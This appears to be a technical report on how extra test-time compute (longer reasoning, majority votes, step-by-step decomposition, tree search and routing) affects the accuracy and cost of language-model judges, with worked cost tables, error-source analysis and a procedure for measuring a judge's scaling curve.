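Suppose GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, judges a solution with eight steps. The instructions and the question take 400 tokens, each step takes 200, and the model writes 2,000 tokens in an ordinary judgment. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) use prices of $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens for this model. The waiting times below assume that the service generates 100 tokens a second and can start every call at once.

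| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of 1,000 solutions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary judgment | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0.26 | 20 s |
| One chain, eight times as long | 1 | 2,000 | 16,000 | $1.66 | 160 s |
| Eight votes | 8 | 16,000 | 16,000 | $2.08 | 20 s |
| One call per step | 8 | 10,400 | 16,000 | $1.91 | 20 s |
| Eight votes on every step | 64 | 83,200 | 128,000 | $15.30 | 20 s |

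One long chain is the cheapest way to write 16,000 tokens because the judge reads the solution only once, but it takes eight times as long as eight votes or separate calls on each step. The same money would buy only six of the eight votes. The separate calls use fewer input tokens than the votes because the call on step 1, for example, doesn't need the other seven steps.

Longer inputs widen the cost gap. At 145,000 tokens, the average length of a record of an agent's work in *OSWorld-Pro*, the long chain would cost $5.95 per thousand items and eight votes would cost $36.40. Some services charge for the input only once when a single request returns several outputs, as in Lail's experiment, and the votes then cost no more than the long chain. Calls on separate steps don't get this saving, because each has a different prompt.

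Each chain also has to be long enough to reach a verdict. In development tests for *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), one critique at low effort used 58,173 output tokens to produce 255 characters of text. Critiques capped at one eighth or one sixteenth of the full budget stopped mid-reasoning and gave no verdict, so a judge like this can't split its budget across eight chains.

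### One long chain against several shorter ones

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares one extended judgment with several independent ones at the same token budget. The judge, ThinkPRM, is a reasoning model that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 written checks of mathematical solutions. In the sequential version, a phrase such as "Let's verify again" made it recheck its own work. In the parallel version, it wrote two or four independent checks and the researchers averaged the scores. The judge used these scores to pick among several answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The two versions performed about equally well, though parallel checks did slightly better in some cases.

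That comparison measures how often the chosen answer was right, which can hide small differences in judging. It also covers only small multiples of the original budget.

A second test in the same paper measured judging directly, on 200 Omni-MATH problems from ProcessBench. When the researchers made the judges check for longer, a judge without the fine-tuning got worse after 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM kept more of its gains. So judging can also suffer the decline that Zhou and colleagues saw when they forced models to keep solving problems, and training can reduce it.

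Li and Wagle's decision questions allow a rough comparison, in which longer reasoning looks much better than repeated votes. On the hard questions, Qwen3.5-4B was right 68.5% of the time with a cap of 512 tokens and 90.1% with a cap of 4,096. The longer setting used about four times as many tokens on average over all questions. If each short judgment had the same 68.5% chance on every hard question, which is close to the best case for voting, and there were only two options, a majority of five votes would be right 82% of the time and a majority of nine 88%. Some of the questions had up to six options, so wrong votes could scatter and voting could do better than this. But some of the hard questions were surely harder than others, which would make it do worse.

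The two studies' results may differ because their judges started with different reasoning lengths. ThinkPRM's ordinary checks already ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, while a 512-token cap cut off more than half of the thoughts in Li and Wagle's test.

### Eight votes against one call per step

Kim and colleagues compared voting with decomposition on ProcessBench, where a solution has 7.56 steps on average. In voting, the judge read the whole solution eight times and named the first wrong step each time, and the most common answer became the verdict. In decomposition, a separate call checked each step, given the question and the earlier steps, and returned 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The earliest step marked 0 became the verdict. The two methods therefore used about the same number of calls.

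A fourth condition combined them by taking a majority vote on every step, with eight votes per step and about 60 calls per solution. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the benchmark's four sets of problems. The R1-Distill models are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Judge | One chain | Eight votes | One call per step | Votes on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
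| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The stepwise method beat voting for all four judges, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. However, an equal number of calls doesn't guarantee equal token use. The paper gives no token counts for these runs, and a call that checks one step may produce far fewer or far more tokens than a call that checks the whole solution.

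The advantage also depends on how hard the problems are. On Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level set, the stepwise method beat voting for all four judges, by 2.3 to 8.5 points. On GSM8K, the grade-school set, voting beat the stepwise method for two of them. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the judge on GSM8K, a single reasoning chain scored 83.9, ahead of voting (82.2) and judging each step separately (80.3), but voting on every step scored 86.6.

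False alarms may explain the weaker results on easy problems. A flawless solution passes only if the judge accepts every step. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps and its errors are independent, a flawless eight-step solution passes 0.97⁸ = 78% of the time. If a flawed solution has its error at step 5, the judge must accept the first four steps and then catch the error. If it catches such errors 80% of the time, it gives the right verdict 0.97⁴ × 0.8 = 71% of the time. Together these rates give an F1 of 74.

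If a judge's errors were independent from call to call, taking three votes on each step would cut false alarms from 3% to 0.3% of sound steps, raise the catch rate from 80% to 90%, and raise F1 to 93. The real judges gained only 2.7 to 8.9 points from voting on every step, even though they probably used eight votes. Many of their errors on individual steps must therefore repeat from call to call.

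Kim and colleagues also examined 90 solutions with correct final answers in which the 7B judge had rejected a step. The rejected step contained an error in 44.4% of them. The judge had rejected correct reasoning in 23.3%, a plan or restatement of the problem in 18.9%, and a fragment that made little sense because of how the software had split the solution in 13.3%. ProcessBench supplies its own steps, but a developer who wants to check ordinary answers step by step has to divide them first.

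### Whether longer reasoning produced the gains

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that a judge's performance always improves as the number of reasoning tokens increases. On ProcessBench, however, the extra tokens come from extra calls, either on the same question or on separate steps, so this result doesn't show that a longer chain is always better. Neither the main text nor the appendices show how F1 changes as one chain gets longer. The closest evidence is that reasoning models scored higher than models that write short explanations, but that comparison changes the model as well as the length.

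In the paper's results, more calls usually raise F1 on this benchmark, and calls on separate steps usually raise it more than repeated calls on the whole solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was an exception on GSM8K, where its score fell with voting alone and with separate steps alone.

Unlike a longer chain, the stepwise method keeps a mistaken verdict on one step from affecting later verdicts, because it judges each step in a separate call without the other verdicts in its input. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports that when a judge checks all the steps in one chain and marks one as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong too.

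### Splitting by criterion, by role and by candidate

A judge can also split a question by criterion, which works for answers without clear steps. Kwok and colleagues did this for the records of coding agents in Terminal-Bench 2. Their judge checked separately whether the agent met every requirement of the task, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. It ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs using any one criterion, and in 78.3% using the average of all three.

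The researchers attribute the gain to simpler questions, since a judge that has to weigh several things at once may focus on the most obvious one. But averaging three scores also reduces noise, even if all three answer the same question. A fair test would compare the three criteria with three repeats of the best one, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't state how many repeats were used for each criterion. Repeating one evaluation sixteen times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, so using three criteria seems to achieve the same gain with fewer calls only if each score came from one call or a few.

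Dividing the work by role has done less well. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges checked 300 claims against fixed evidence. A hearing with separate roles got no more claims right than a vote did. It decided 166 claims, compared with 203 for a single judge, and was right slightly more often on those it decided (78% compared with 75%).

When choosing among many candidate answers, scoring several in one call can work better than scoring each separately. Buvanesh and colleagues had models pick the best of 128 of their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the solutions into groups of four, scores each group in one call, and repeats this with new groups. One round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring every solution alone.

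At its best, SCORPIO was 2 to 7 points more accurate than the strongest alternative on the mathematics and puzzle problems, and about equal on code. Across the tests, it matched or beat the alternative's best accuracy at 17% to 42% lower cost. According to the researchers, this is because a model compares solutions better when it sees them side by side, and because the budget allows more scores per solution. However, larger groups can reduce accuracy, as groups of eight increased consistent errors on the coding problems.

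Buvanesh and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining error more repeats could remove. If p is the chance that the judge scores a wrong solution at least as high as a right one, then

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which falls to zero when the judge always orders the pair the same way. As compute grew, the variance kept falling and the bias levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error. A judge with a large compute budget makes nearly the same wrong choices every time. Averaged over six settings, its accuracy stayed 14.3 points below that of a perfect selector.

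### Tree search in MCTS-Judge

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, combined all three kinds of compute. Their judge decides whether a program does what a problem asks, without running it. MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many paths through a tree of choices and spends more effort on those that have done well. It works in four steps:

1. The judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether its logic covers every required function. It then takes another question with its earlier answers in view, and continues to a maximum depth of nine.
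2. The majority of these answers, together with an overall assessment, gives the path's verdict.
3. GPT-4o has already written test cases from the problem statement. The judge traces the program line by line on three of them, seven times each, and predicts that the program is correct only if it passes all three.
4. The path earns a reward if its verdict agrees with that prediction. The search follows eight paths, favours questions that have earned rewards, and takes the final verdict from one path, with a higher chance for those with more reward.

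In one example, the task is to write a program that checks whether two words have the same characters, ignoring how often each occurs. The program sorts both words and compares the results, so it wrongly rejects "aab" and "ab". When the judge gave a direct verdict, it called the program an efficient anagram check and accepted it. In MCTS-Judge, the eight narrow checks correctly rejected the program by five votes to three.

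Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B-Instruct, an open model, on 100 competition-level problems from the APPS benchmark.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One direct verdict | 41 |
| Majority vote over the narrow questions | 54 |
| Tree search, reward for agreement among verdicts | 65 |
| Tree search, reward from the judge's own assessment | 65 |
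| Tree search, reward from traced test cases | 78 |
| The same, with the judge helping to choose the next question | 80 |

Splitting the question added 13 points, the search added another 11, and the traced test cases added 13 more. A stronger model wrote the test cases, so their gain does not come from extra compute alone. With 100 problems, each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so the 2 points from the final change could be chance.

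The low starting point also inflates the total gain, because this model's direct verdicts were right less often than a coin flip would be. On the same problems, the four other judges in the study gained 6 to 17 points from the full method.

The paper reports that MCTS-Judge used about 2,065 reasoning tokens per problem, plus 412 for tracing, while OpenAI's o1-preview used 5,631 and was right 75% of the time. But tracing three test cases seven times each takes 21 calls, which would leave about 20 tokens for each line-by-line trace. The paper describes the 412 tokens as used "in parallelization", so the figure probably covers only one of the parallel calls. If so, the comparison reflects waiting time better than total token use. It also leaves out the tokens GPT-4o used to write and check the test cases.

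### Whether longer thinking leaves less for voting to do

A developer could pay for both longer thinking and more votes. The case against doing so goes like this:

1. Longer thinking raises q on some items.
2. It also makes a judge's repeated verdicts more alike, which pushes q towards 0 or 1.
3. Voting can change the result only on items where the verdicts differ.
4. So voting gains less as thinking gets longer, and the two together gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

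The first premise is true for many judges up to some length, as the gains on Li and Wagle's hard questions show. It is false for judges whose accuracy has already levelled off. The third premise follows from how voting works.

Only the second premise is uncertain. It always holds for judges that become very accurate, because two calls to a yes-or-no judge with accuracy μ can disagree on at most 2μ(1 − μ) of items. That limit is 31% at an accuracy of 81% and 10% at 95%. At lower accuracies, accuracy doesn't determine how alike the verdicts are. The next table shows an invented judge that is right 71% of the time with short thinking, and two ways longer thinking could raise that to 80%. Half of the items are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard.

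| Judge | q, easy | q, medium | q, hard | 1 vote | 3 votes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short thinking | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.710 | 0.733 | 2.3 |
| Long thinking, verdicts settle | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.3 |
| Long thinking, hard items become possible | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 5.0 |

If longer thinking makes a judge's verdicts consistent, voting can add almost no accuracy. If the judge instead starts to sometimes get right the items it nearly always got wrong, its verdicts vary more and voting improves accuracy by more than twice as much as before. The argument is valid only for the first kind of judge.

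The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrows a judge's score distribution, and Dadkhahi and colleagues found that the verdict is almost certain once the reasoning is written. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports scores clustered near 0 and 1. All three results describe the probabilities at the end of a single reasoning chain, and different chains can still end in different verdicts. Judging each item twice with short reasoning and twice with long reasoning would test the premise directly.

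QwQ-32B gained far less from voting than its weaker preview release. This seems to support the argument, but the two are different models, and nothing shows that thinking length caused the difference.

In Kim and colleagues' results on decomposition, however, better judging didn't always leave less for voting to add. Voting added more to the stepwise method than to a single chain for three of the four judges: 8.9 points compared with 6.4 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 4.2 compared with 2.3 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 2.7 compared with 2.3 for QwQ-32B. For QwQ-32B-Preview it added less, 7.1 compared with 20.6. But these judges improved because they answered narrower questions, not because each chain was longer, and voting on each step can correct false alarms that don't arise when judges vote on the whole solution.

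No study found for this report varies both thinking length and the number of votes for the same judge on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch came closest by running a panel at medium and high effort, but their panel combined different models instead of repeated calls to one model. *Process Reward Models That Think* compares length with votes at a few matched budgets but has no condition that increases both. It is still unknown whether the gains from longer thinking and more votes add up, overlap or reinforce each other.

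## Which judging tasks leave room for improvement

Longer reasoning and more votes can only correct errors that change when the judge gets more compute, so how much a judge can improve on a task depends on the kind of errors it makes.

### Headroom and the four kinds of error

Let A(t, k) be a judge's accuracy when it thinks for up to t tokens and the majority of k verdicts decides. The model, the prompt and the test items stay fixed. Headroom at the current setting is

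headroom = (highest A(t, k) over all t and k) − A(current t, current k).

Suppose a judge gets 76 of 100 items right with one short call. Its 24 errors can be of four kinds.

| Kind of error | How to measure it | Errors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting noise | Add votes at the current thinking length | 4 (accuracy rises from 76 to 80) |
| Reasoning errors | Allow longer thinking as well | 10 (accuracy rises from 80 to 90) |
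| Label errors | Ask experts to recheck the labels of the remaining errors | 6 |
| Persistent errors | Count what is left | 4 |

The headroom here is 14 points, the sum of voting noise and reasoning errors. The split between them can depend on which is measured first. If longer thinking alone raised accuracy to 89% and voting then added one point, thinking would account for 13 of the 14 points and voting for 1. A new prompt, a tool or a better model may still fix the persistent errors, but extra compute for the same judge won't.

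### How wrong labels cap measured accuracy

If 10 of 100 yes-or-no items have the wrong label, a judge that is right on 90% of both the correctly and the wrongly labelled items will have a measured accuracy of 82%. Its verdicts match the label on 81 of the 90 correctly labelled items, and on the one wrongly labelled item that it gets wrong. Of its 18 apparent errors, 9 are correct verdicts.

A perfect judge would score only 90% on this test. In general, if a judge's true accuracy is a, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

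measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Each point of real improvement raises measured accuracy by only 1 − 2e points, or 0.8 in the example. The cap no longer applies if the judge makes the same mistakes as the labellers. A judge that copied all ten wrong labels could score 100%, and correcting its mistakes would lower its score.

Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of e. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by AI models, had pairs of people check 90 responses for rubric violations, and they agreed on 88.9% of them. A language-model judge matched the annotators 86.7% of the time. The paper fairly concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other, but the judge may still have room to improve. If each person errs independently at the same rate, 88.9% agreement implies that e is about 5.9%, so a perfect judge would match a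 single annotator 94.1% of the time. This judge's true accuracy would be about 92%, and label errors would account for less than half of its disagreements with the annotators. The 88.9% figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is about six points either way.

A second method is to check a sample of labels by hand. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a Tamil speaker has finished talking, used two sources for each label. The labels were 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they differed, for a weighted average of 97.1%. These figures come from one listener's check of 197 clips, and three of that listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 86.1%, and the paper calls the 11-point gap headroom. Under the definition above, the gap is only an upper limit on headroom, because more compute may not close it.

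Researchers can also relabel the test set and count a verdict as correct if it matches either labeller. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did this for a trained classifier, whose accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.0%. The paper attributes 11% of the errors to label disagreement, although the rise in accuracy implies about 8%. This rule tends to exaggerate the effect of the labels, because it accepts any verdict on a yes-or-no item when the labellers disagree, but label disagreement still explained only a small part of the error.

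### Judges with reasoning on and off

The most direct way to find reasoning errors is to run one model on the same items with and without reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* did this with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on nearly 5,400 items from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The judge compared two answers at the same temperature in both modes. The prompts were almost identical, but the one without reasoning asked for a "short" explanation.

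On all three benchmarks, reasoning improved accuracy most per extra token on mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The next table gives overall results by model size, in billions of parameters. The last column shows the token use of a judge that reasoned on almost every item, relative to one that never did.

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Token use |
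|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.3 | 28% | 19.1 times |
| 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 25% | 6.3 times |
| 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 5.7 | 32% | 6.4 times |

The paper uses "headroom" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean the accuracy available from picking the better mode whenever the two disagree. It reports that this headroom shrinks as models grow. The gain from switching reasoning on doesn't shrink steadily with model size, since the 8B model gained more than the 4B model. At every size, reasoning removed between a quarter and a third of the errors, so a judge with fewer errors tends to gain fewer points.

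Two of the paper's cases show how reasoning can help or hurt. One question depended on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes a second factor. Without reasoning, the judge preferred a detailed answer that miscounted the contribution of 49, but with reasoning it did the calculation and chose the correct answer. The other was a medical question about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork. The judge chose the right answer without reasoning, but reasoning led it to a wrong one.

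### Reasoning only on some items

If reasoning corrects some verdicts and spoils others, a judge should ideally use it only where it helps. *Reasoning Is Not Free* presents a router called RACER, a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers and decides whether the judge should reason. It is trained to maximize the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget C, where a call without reasoning costs 1.

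Training turns the budget into a price λ per unit of cost. The router maximises

share of correct verdicts − λ × average cost,

and the price rises when spending exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. If reasoning costs six times as much as a plain call and λ is 0.02, the extra cost counts as 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. Reasoning is then worthwhile only on items where it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 points.

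To help the router work on questions unlike those in its training data, the researchers also gave more weight to the training items it did badly on, in proportion to e^((r̄ − r)/τ). Here r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average, and a smaller τ strengthens the weighting. A similar rule can give more weight to expensive items, but they switched it off for the benchmark tests.

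The next table shows a test with a different pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for plain verdicts and a reasoning model derived from Llama for the rest.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| Reason on random items, budget 2 | 73.0 | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget 2 | 79.4 | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget 3 | 80.9 | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.12 |

RACER with a budget of 3 was a point more accurate than reasoning on every item, at 70% of the cost. With Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4, it beat the best of three existing routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Training RACER took about 40,000 answer pairs with known preferences, which many developers won't have. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason did not work as a substitute, because all three Qwen3 models answered yes on more than 99% of items.

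### RewardBench by category

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a similar comparison on RewardBench with smaller Qwen3 models and showed the models every pair in both orders. As alternatives to reasoning, they also tested combining several plain outputs, which took three times the compute, and adding a written rubric to the prompt. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the share of items it got wrong both with and without reasoning.

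| Category | Plain | Several outputs | Rubric | Reasoning | Wrong in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 2.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 17.3 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 87.7 | 9.6 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 96.1 | 1.9 |

Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation of a plain verdict, less than the combined outputs, and gained far more everywhere except in ordinary chat. Combining outputs gained 0.3 to 1.6 points, so voting noise was a small part of this judge's error. (The overlap counts behind the last column imply a plain accuracy of 81.6% on mathematics and code, not 77.1%, so that row is less certain than the others.)

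Here too, the gain from reasoning did not always shrink with model size. In ordinary chat it fell from 19 points for the 0.6B model to 7 for the 1.7B model and 1 for the 4B model, but in hard chat it grew from 2 points to 14 and then 19. Even with reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing. To gain from reasoning, a judge must be capable enough to use it and still make errors that it can correct.

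### Mathematics, code and agent records

Judges that start with little or no reasoning make mostly reasoning errors in mathematics and code. In those areas, Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge gained 19 points and got only 1.9% of items wrong in both modes. Label errors should also be rare in RewardBench's code pairs, because one answer in each pair contains a known bug.

Judges that already reason have less room to improve at grading proofs. In Grayzel's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve when it reasoned four times as long, and some of the judges' errors came from the grading scale. Labels also matter more for step-by-step arguments, since experts could not agree on how to label many of the solutions collected for ProcessBench.

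Judging records of agents' work is the clearest case where all the kinds of error matter. Voting over repeated verdicts improved most judges on RuVerBench's coding logs, by up to four points, which suggests that some of their errors were random. In *OSWorld-Pro*, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about seven points, so reasoning errors were larger. Its best score was still 13 points below the human score. Label errors can't explain most of that gap, so persistent errors are probably the largest part.

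### Safety, precise instructions and factual claims

Safety judging depends on a policy, and longer reasoning can't supply a policy the judge hasn't been given. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, a rubric that defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing safe requests raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning. With the rubric, the judge was wrong on 4.7% of items, so the prompt caused at least half of the errors on the 9.6% of items it had got wrong both with and without reasoning. The rubric lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, although the researchers describe its advantage as consistent across model sizes.

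When AI judges assess whether an answer follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, their errors are mostly persistent. The labels are nearly always right because a program can check such rules. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests on this kind of item, GPT-4o chose the better answer 56.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose only to 57.5% when the researchers supplied judging principles they had selected for leading to the correct verdict. Their trained meta-judge did much better by filtering sampled judgments, so some samples must have contained sound checks. But the program that supplies the labels could replace the judge on these items.

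Most errors on factual claims are probably persistent too, because a judge that doesn't know a fact won't find it by reasoning for longer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* supports this, reporting small or negative gains on knowledge questions, which make up half of JudgeBench. In Dadkhahi and colleagues' experiment, going from four votes to twelve lowered majority-vote accuracy on factual items. Label errors are harder to rule out for factual claims than for word limits, because two language models supplied the factuality labels in RewardBench 2. A search tool might help a judge more than longer reasoning or more votes.

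### Open-ended preferences

When a judge predicts which answer people prefer, disagreement between people can set a low ceiling on its accuracy. Lambert and colleagues estimate this ceiling at 60 to 70% for older preference sets, and Liu and colleagues' results fit that estimate. On the half of the PPE benchmark that contains human preferences, 15 judges and reward models scored between 56.6% and 68.3%. Taking 32 votes instead of one call at temperature 0 raised DeepSeek-GRM's score only from 64.7% to 65.3%. Mistakes shared across models could also explain these results.

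People disagree a lot about open-ended conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. The judge's agreement with the winning label rose with the level of human agreement. Even on unanimous items, where human disagreement can't explain the errors, a judge that gave a graded score reached only 0.63 agreement, compared with 0.93 for one that gave a yes-or-no verdict. Most of that difference came from the choice of scale, and asking the judge to explain itself lowered both figures slightly.

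A similar pattern appears when models label texts instead of judging answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with people much less on texts that divided human coders, and that 13 models also disagreed more with each other on those texts.

Two studies of how chatbots respond to pushback from users attribute most of the judge's errors to unclear categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and annotator, and 0.54 between two annotators. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports 0.405 to 0.469 between judge and people, and 0.395 between people, from only 30 shared items. As with *EUDAIMONIA*, these similar figures don't show that the judge has no room to improve, because a perfect judge would agree with an annotator more than two fallible annotators agree with each other. With two equally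 common labels and independent mistakes, two annotators who each err at rate e have a kappa of (1 − 2e)², while a perfect judge and one annotator have a kappa of 1 − 2e. If people reach 0.54 with each other, a perfect judge would reach about 0.73 with one of them. This calculation assumes that each item has a right answer, which may not be true where the category is vague.

AI judges sometimes err even when the human labels are reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people rated 300 responses, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The study's two small judges mostly repeated their own scores but still diverged from the human ratings, so most of their error was persistent.

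In an early test of general preferences, in April 2025, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did worse on 300 RewardBench items than a model with 236 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for judging. They concluded that long chains of reasoning do not significantly improve a general judge. That result is 18 months old, and an accuracy near 85% on 300 items has a margin of error of about four points. The two judges also differed in their underlying model and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues changed only the reasoning mode and found an average gain of 10.5 points on RewardBench for the 4B model. Almost none of that gain came from ordinary chat, so DeepSeek-R1 may have had little to gain on the parts of the test closest to everyday preference.

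### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that room for improvement depends on the prompt. Doctors increasingly use software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation, and a judge can compare the note with the transcript. The researchers built pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single error. The flawed note left out a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202. Their score is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower rating, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

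Eight versions of a judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves it no statement to check. Averaging eight calls raised the best design on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634, so random variation between calls was a small part of the problem.

The researchers then raised the reasoning effort and token limit for four prompts on 131 omissions they had held back for testing. For the last row, they split the task instead. One call listed about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then marked each fact as present or absent.

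| Prompt | No reasoning | High effort | Change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a score | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| The same, with a list of facts to look for | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Carefully engineered prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Prompt evolved by an automatic optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |
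| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not reported | |

The evolved prompt tells the judge to list the facts and then check them one by one, so the judge needs room to write. It was the weakest of the four prompts with no reasoning, but it matched the plain prompt with high effort. The engineered prompt scored much higher without reasoning and gained almost nothing from high effort. Its high-effort figure comes from a single run, and its range overlaps that of the plain prompt, so the size of the difference between the two is uncertain.

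Reasoning appeared to help the judge with omissions under the evolved prompt but not under the engineered one. Separate verdicts brought a larger improvement, without any reasoning. When the note still mentioned the omitted information elsewhere, scores stayed close to 0.5 for all four prompts, however much the judge reasoned.

The labels also depended on the wording. The researchers checked 98 reference notes from two public collections against the matching transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, so they built their answer key from the transcripts. When two models graded how serious each omission was, their agreement (kappa) was 0.177 without written criteria and 0.662 with them, though the second comparison also used different models and items.

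Changing the judge model also changed the results. Given the same plain request for a score, the original judge flagged about 5% of notes with omissions and 6% of clean ones, no better than chance. A Gemini model flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and 1% to 4% of clean ones. Its service doesn't let users turn off reasoning, so the change of model and the extra reasoning may both have contributed.

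## How to measure a judge's scaling curve

A scaling curve describes one judge, prompt and task. The procedure below measures accuracy first against the number of verdicts and then against thinking length.

### Fix the judge and the scoring rules

Before making any calls, write down the model version, prompt, temperature, token cap, and rules for extracting verdicts and scoring ties. Save the full text of every output, because a faulty extraction rule is hard to spot from the extracted verdicts alone.

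Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked nine models to choose A or B in 18 dilemmas with no right answer. At first, their software accepted any A or B that appeared anywhere in an output. On one dilemma, it extracted a letter from 26 Claude Haiku 4.5 outputs that were refusals or hedges. They then switched to a rule that accepts an output only if it begins with A or B.

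It is safer to always count unreadable outputs as wrong than to drop them, because dropping them raises measured accuracy if they tend to occur on hard items. When the judge chooses between two answers, a tie should earn half a point, since counting ties as wrong inflated the gains in Lail's experiment.

It helps to randomise the order of the answers on each call and to record that order, because randomising alone can hide a bias. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 returned B on all 20 calls in each order. Averaged over the two orders, its verdicts seemed evenly split between the options, although it had picked the same letter every time. A judge that did this would be right on half its calls, and adding more votes would not help. Comparing accuracy in the two orders reveals the problem. A few items can have the same majority letter in both orders by chance, since this happens about a third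 of the time for a model with no preference and 20 calls in each order.

The judge should run at the same temperature during measurement as it will in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a judge that replies with one word always returns its likelier verdict, which is also what a majority of unlimited votes would return at temperature 1. A curve measured at 0 therefore starts at the accuracy that the curve at 1 reaches only with unlimited votes. If the service reports token probabilities, a one-word judge needs only one call per item at temperature 1. That call gives q, the probability of the right verdict, and the binomial formula gives the rest of the curve. A judge that reasons first needs repeated calls.

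### Decide how many items to label

Suppose the aim is to detect a two-point gain from longer thinking, with both settings tested on the same items. On each item, the longer setting corrects the verdict (+1), spoils it (−1) or leaves it as right or wrong as before (0). If d is the share of items that change and δ is the average gain, the variance of this difference is d − δ². Miller's sample-size formula, for one call per item at each setting, becomes

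n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Corrected | Spoiled | Gain (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2 | about 780 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 | about 1,950 |
| 11% | 9% | 2 | about 3,910 |

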